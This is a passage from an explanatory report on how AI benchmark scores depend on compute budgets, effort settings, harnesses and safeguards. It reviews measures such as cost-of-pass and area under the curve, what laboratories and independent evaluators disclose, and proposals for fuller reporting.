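Once the evaluator has chosen a unit, they can plot each model's score as a curve against the compute used. METR's note of July 2026 reviews five measures that reduce such a curve to one number. The table gives invented curves for models A and B that match the scores and costs in the first example.

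| Spending per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 48% | 25% |
| $0.04 | 54% | 35% |
| $0.08 | 59% | 45% |
| $0.16 | 62% | 55% |
| $0.32 | 63% | 65% |
| $0.64 | 63% | 75% |

Most evaluations report the score at a fixed level of spending. At $0.16, A leads by 7 points. Reporting one level is enough if both models level off at a fairly low cost, but here B is still improving and leads by 12 points at $0.64.

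An evaluator can instead report the score at the plateau, where more compute no longer helps. In the table, A plateaus at 63%, but B does not plateau, so its 75% is only a lower bound. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches 95% of its unlimited accuracy and stays there. For the model it tested, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tried, on GSM8K and MATH-500, but no budget met the definition on AIME.

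Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed target score works well for tracking how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. A reaches 55% for about $0.05 and B for $0.16. At a target of 65%, B needs $0.32 and A never gets there, so A has no finite cost at that target. METR adds that this measure would describe progress fully only if new models reached every score at the same fraction of the old cost. In practice, new models also seem to reach scores that older models could not reach at any cost.

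Developers' claims about savings often compare two models at nearly the same score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's peak score on a programming benchmark at half the cost per task. But scores often rise slowly near the peak, so Fable 5 might also have come within 0.5% of its own peak at a much cheaper setting. A fair estimate of the saving would compare the cheapest settings at which the two models reach the same score.

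Where scores keep rising, an evaluator can report the returns to spending, such as the points gained per doubling, which is 10 for B. If the curve follows a power law, the better figure is the elasticity, the percentage increase in score for each 1% increase in spending. Neither figure includes the level of the score, so B looks better than A even at $0.04, where it is 19 points behind. A single slope is also misleading for a curve that bends, such as A's, which rises 6 points with the first doubling and none with the last.

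The fifth measure, the score net of cost, requires a dollar value V for a correct answer. The best spending x is the one that maximises V · s(x) − x. With V = $1, the best choice in the table is A at $0.08, which is worth $0.59 − $0.08 = $0.51 per question, compared with $0.39 for B at its best. With V = $10, B at $0.64 is worth $6.86, and A is worth at most $6.04. METR converts these values back into scores by finding the score that would be worth the same at no cost. With V = $1, that score is 51% for A and 39% for B.

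This measure avoids the need to choose an arbitrary budget, but it requires an assumption about what answers are worth, which differs between users. Their value also may not rise in proportion to the score. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody needs to check the work.

METR also proposes comparing agents with people by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which the agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. For NanoGPT, METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, and that the agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000. The horizon is undefined if an agent does better than people at every level of spending.

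### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy by dividing them:

cost-of-pass = C / R,

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, a user needs 1/R of them on average to get one correct answer. For the original example, this gives $0.10 / 0.60 = $0.17 for A and $0.16 / 0.55 = $0.29 for B. A is both more accurate and cheaper per correct answer, even though it uses two and a half times as many tokens.

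The formula assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer for free. A model that is right 1% of the time and costs $0.001 per attempt has a cost-of-pass of $0.10, which is lower than that of A or B. If checking each answer costs $0.05, the cost per correct answer becomes $5.10 for this model, $0.25 for A and $0.38 for B.

Cost-of-pass is also meant for one problem at a time. If A always solves 60 questions out of 100 and never solves the others, its cost-of-pass is $0.10 on the first group and infinite on the second, so the overall figure of $0.17 is wrong for every question. Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by assigning each problem to a human expert when that is cheaper. With this option, the average cost per problem on AIME 2024 was $2.03 with o3-mini and $14.01 with GPT-4o. Most of that money presumably pays for experts on problems the models could not solve reliably.

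They also found that majority voting has little or no economic benefit. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a vote over three responses raised accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. At A's price, cost-of-pass would rise from $0.17 to $0.46. But this measure understates the value of voting, which is mainly useful when nobody can check the answers.

### Area under the curve

Another approach is to average the whole curve. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, define the Anytime Index as

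Σₜ ½(Q*ₜ + Q*ₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / ((b_T − b₁) · Q_max),

where b₁ to b_T are the budgets, Q*ₜ is the best score up to budget bₜ, and Q_max is the highest score that any of the compared methods achieves. The numerator is the area under the curve, so a model that reaches a good score early gets a higher index than one that reaches it late.

The result depends on the range of budgets and on the axis. In the invented table, the average height of the curve on a linear axis is 61.7% for A and 61.6% for B, and more than half of the weight falls between $0.32 and $0.64. If the evaluator stops at $0.32, A leads by 60.4% to 52.7%. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of the budget equal weight, A leads by 58.7% to 50.0% over the full range. An area is therefore useful only when the range and weights reflect the budgets users are likely to have.

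Using the best score so far also hides declines. In the same experiments, gpt-oss-120b averaged 43.9% on AIME 2024 across the tested budgets but scored only 32.0% at the largest one. Its index was 54.4% because an earlier, higher score still counted. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the average accuracy over 32 budgets next to the accuracy at the largest budget, which makes such a decline easier to spot.

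### One long run or separate runs

All of these measures depend on how the evaluator obtained the curve. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues cut complete reasoning traces at budgets from 200 to 1,600 tokens and asked the model to answer from what it had written so far. The model could not plan for the cut, so such a curve can understate how well it would do if it knew about a small budget in advance. METR recommends telling agents both their budget and how the evaluator will score them.

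Curves from a single run can also be too high. METR's NanoGPT curves plotted the best result so far at each point in a run, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose during the runs. When METR remeasured the final programs, they were no faster than the starting program. Random variation in the timings had made some of the many changes the agents tried look like improvements. If the timings have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 100 changes that have no effect will appear about 2.5% faster. Remeasuring the best program at each budget removes this bias.

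Separate runs at each budget avoid the first problem, but they cost more, and each point on the curve has its own random error. The evaluator still has to decide whether every question gets the same budget or whether the model may spend less on easy questions and more on hard ones. A model can score higher when it averages $0.10 per question than when each question is capped at $0.10, so two curves are comparable only if they use the same rule.

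## What laboratories and evaluators disclose

Readers can allow for unequal test conditions only if the publisher of a score states them. Developers state some of these conditions, often in footnotes, and several independent evaluators also publish how much each score cost to produce.

### OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published scores on 40 benchmarks for Astra, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol and four rivals, though many scores are missing. The table below lists the test conditions that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives.

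| Condition | What OpenAI states |
|---|---|
| Effort setting | Each score is the highest "at any effort"; the winning level is not named |
| Token budget | None |
| Time and turn limits | Given for two cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Responses per question | Given for one benchmark, SRE-Bench |
| Voting | Not mentioned |
| Tools | Labelled on two benchmarks |
| Rival models | Different conditions on several benchmarks |

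Because OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort, Astra's results may come from different settings on different benchmarks. Choosing the highest score also inflates results by chance, as does choosing the best of several temperatures. With six equally good settings and a standard error of 2 points on each score, the reported score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. OpenAI does not state how many settings it tried for each rival.

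The limits matter most on a test that OpenAI built from recent browser vulnerabilities, in which a model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, the benchmark's limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's score in the table but 3.4 times Sol's score in the footnote. Astra might also have scored higher with looser limits, so neither ratio is certain.

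The footnotes list other differences in how Astra and its rivals were tested. On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, Claude's scores come from a version with three modifications. On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, Astra received an extra message about writing clean code, though it finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5. But on a medical benchmark, OpenAI ran all the Claude models itself with the same grader and length adjustment.

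Two companies can also publish different scores for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in OpenAI's table and 19.6% in Anthropic's table, which the software company Vellum reproduces. That 1.5-point difference is larger than some leads between models. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Astra leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.7 points in OpenAI's table.

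Some of OpenAI's reporting is better than this. For SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports both models' scores with one attempt (88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol) and with four (99.2% and 68.7%). That avoids the confusion in the Grok 3 dispute. It also reports time as well as accuracy for a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

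### Scores with a price attached

OpenAI put more emphasis on cost when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also claims that it scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

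A lower cost can come from fewer tokens or lower prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are 20% lower than its predecessor's for new input and output, and 60% lower for text it has already processed. Cutting the cost to a third would require about 58% fewer tokens if nearly all of the cost came from output, but only about 17% fewer if nearly all of it came from already processed text. The cost ratio alone therefore doesn't show how much more efficiently the new model reasons.

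The cost ratio between competing models also depends on their effort settings. Fable 5.2 is very expensive at its highest setting, and it might have scored almost as well at a cheaper one. A fuller disclosure would give each model's score, cost and token count at several settings.

### When another model answers

Anthropic's disclosures also raise the question of whether the named model produced all the answers. Claude Fable has safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, every prompt went to Opus 4.8.

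Evaluators have handled blocked tasks in at least four ways:

- In Anthropic's AutomationBench results, Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened, as Vellum notes.
- On the medical benchmark, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused.
- For Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam, the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model.
- On two other benchmarks, OpenAI reported scores from Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

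Suppose a model's safeguards block 10 of 100 tasks, and the model solves 72 of the other 90. Its score is 72% if blocked tasks count as failures and 80% if the evaluator excludes them. If a weaker model answers the blocked tasks and gets half right, the score is 77%. Someone choosing a product needs a score that includes the effect of the safeguards, while someone studying the underlying model needs one without it.

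Anthropic gives effort settings for some results. It reported that its new model, Fable 5, had the highest FrontierCode score of any frontier model "even at medium effort", and cited this as evidence that the model used tokens efficiently. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes a correction stating that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at maximum effort as an earlier version had said. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, are averages of five trials.

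### One model with two harnesses

Test conditions can affect scores more than reasoning effort does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its history, and this harness "changes two settings".

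ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's score and total cost at six effort settings in each of two harnesses, showing how much the harness mattered. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
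|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 81 points at low effort. With the adapter, every increase in effort also lowered the total cost, presumably because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and each move requires another request to the model. An effort setting therefore doesn't measure compute, even within one model on one benchmark. The best results here were among the cheapest, but readers of a chart with effort on its horizontal axis could assume they were the most expensive.

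The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% did not come from the adapter, so the widely repeated comparison with Astra's 99.9% changes both the model and the harness. But the headline goes too far, because Astra still scored 62.7% with the standard harness. If Sol's score came from the same harness, as seems likely, the gap between the models shrinks from 92 points to 55, which is still very large.

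ARC Prize now plans to list results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. It uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Scores from the two are not directly comparable.

### What independent evaluators publish

| Evaluator | Conditions stated | Published with the score |
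|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Effort setting and harness | Cost of the run |
| Artificial Analysis | Effort setting and use of a fallback model | Output tokens, cost per task and time per task |
| Vals AI | Effort setting, output cap, temperature and top-p | Margin of error |
| AISI | Token budget per task | Scores at other budgets |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model a score of 65, with 275 million output tokens over the whole index and an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task. The company lists a score of 57 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with 54.3 million tokens over the index and $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task. Fable scored 8 points higher but used about five times as many tokens and cost about four times as much per task. These figures do not establish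 which model would be better at equal cost.

GPT-6 Astra defaults to medium effort, so customers who never change the setting are not using the configuration that scored 57. Scores also depend on the version of the index. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1, while the score of 57 comes from version 5. Someone comparing a September score with a November one could therefore conclude that a model is weaker when the test was actually harder.

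Artificial Analysis also plots models by score and cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November, but OpenAI's models occupied most of the frontier, which a ranking by score alone would not show. For its separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis runs OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's programming software. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code and cost about 40% less (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both the model and the software differ, so this is a comparison of two products.

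Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the model ran at maximum effort with an output cap of 128,000 tokens. It lists the temperature and top-p as "default", which is less informative than a number because a developer can change its defaults. The page also gives a margin for most benchmarks, ranging from zero to almost 6 points, and covers most of the questions in the first table.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed position on test-time compute budgets of any public body. It tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how reliably a model succeeds and how difficult a task it can complete at each budget. AISI recommends publishing the full curve of score against budget, particularly when the score may still be rising at the largest budget tested. It is also sharing its methods with international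 partners.

METR has usually published a single time horizon for each model. In its original time-horizon study, it gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off.

### Two proposals for better reporting

Noam Brown, who has proposed plotting performance against compute, argued in his 2026 conference talk that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety, as longer reasoning, additional software and teams of agents raise performance. He also proposed that developers update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do, to reflect realistic high-compute use.

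OpenAI classed Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical" under its own framework, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. A low limit on turns or tokens could make a model test below that level. Sol's score on the browser test doubled when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI also removed the six-hour limit for its own models on another cybersecurity benchmark to measure their full ability, though it reports that this made little difference.

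Brown's proposal does not specify what counts as realistic. A sensible limit would depend on how much a successful attack is worth to the attacker, not on what evaluators usually spend. Since both prices and the value of an attack change, developers would have to review the limit regularly.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RL. They want researchers to report curves comparing the base and RL models at equal numbers of attempts, along with the sampling settings and the variation between runs. Researchers should also check for contaminated test questions, check whether small changes to a judging model's instructions alter the result, and track how often each model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

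Training can make a model attempt more questions without making it more accurate. Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions that models left unanswered, then compared accuracy within each model family on the questions that all its models had attempted.

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% |
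| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The two Qwen reasoning models answered over 2,400 questions that the original model had not answered, but they were no more accurate on the questions it had also answered. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, some of those extra attempts will raise the score, even if most are wrong. Nearly all of the change had already appeared in R1-Distill, which learned by imitating worked solutions, so RL is not the only cause. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was 7 points more accurate on the shared questions and also attempted more questions.

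This standard suits research on training methods better than product launches, because outsiders cannot test a commercial model as it was before RL. The recommendations on sampling settings, variation and unanswered questions apply to both.

### Objections to publishing curves

Cost is a good reason not to demand a full curve for every benchmark. The twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table cost about $359,000, and ten runs of each would cost about $3.6 million. One run often provides the scores at all lower budgets, as earlier sections explained, but each effort setting requires a separate run. An evaluator can start with two settings far apart and add more if the scores or costs differ enough to affect the comparison.

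Hidden reasoning also limits what outsiders can check. ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved, and OpenAI notes that its research environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. An independent test through the public interface can measure score, cost, elapsed time and billed tokens, but it cannot show whether the model reasoned well or whether a developer could get a higher score with settings that customers do not have.

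Developers can also choose budgets that make their models look better. A company with low prices may plot scores against dollars, while one whose model writes briefly may plot them against tokens. Either could end the chart just before a rival's model overtakes its own. A curve is harder to manipulate than a single score, but only if it covers a wide range of budgets. Evaluators can reduce the risk by fixing the range, the unit and the rule for choosing settings before they see the results, and by publishing the raw token counts so that others can redraw the chart.

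The most practical objection is that people want one number. If performance on a benchmark levels off early, a single score loses little information. Otherwise, the most useful single figure for customers is probably the score at the default effort setting, reported with its cost, because that is the performance they will get if they change nothing. The highest score can appear beside it. For judging danger, the high-compute score should come first, since an attacker has no reason to keep the default.

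### Before comparing two scores

A large gap can survive some differences in test conditions, as Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 probably does. A gap of a few points usually cannot. To judge a comparison, a reader needs to know:

1. Whether both models faced the same version of the benchmark, and what happened to tasks that a model refused or passed to another model.
2. How many responses each model gave per question, and how the evaluator chose among them.
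3. Which effort setting, output cap and total budget applied, and how often responses reached a limit.
4. How many tokens each model actually used, and what they cost at the time.
5. Which harness and tools each model had.
6. Who ran each test, and whether every model got the same amount of tuning.
7. How many questions and repeated runs lie behind each score, and how large the margin of error is.
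8. If the claim is about training, how the starting model performs under the same conditions.
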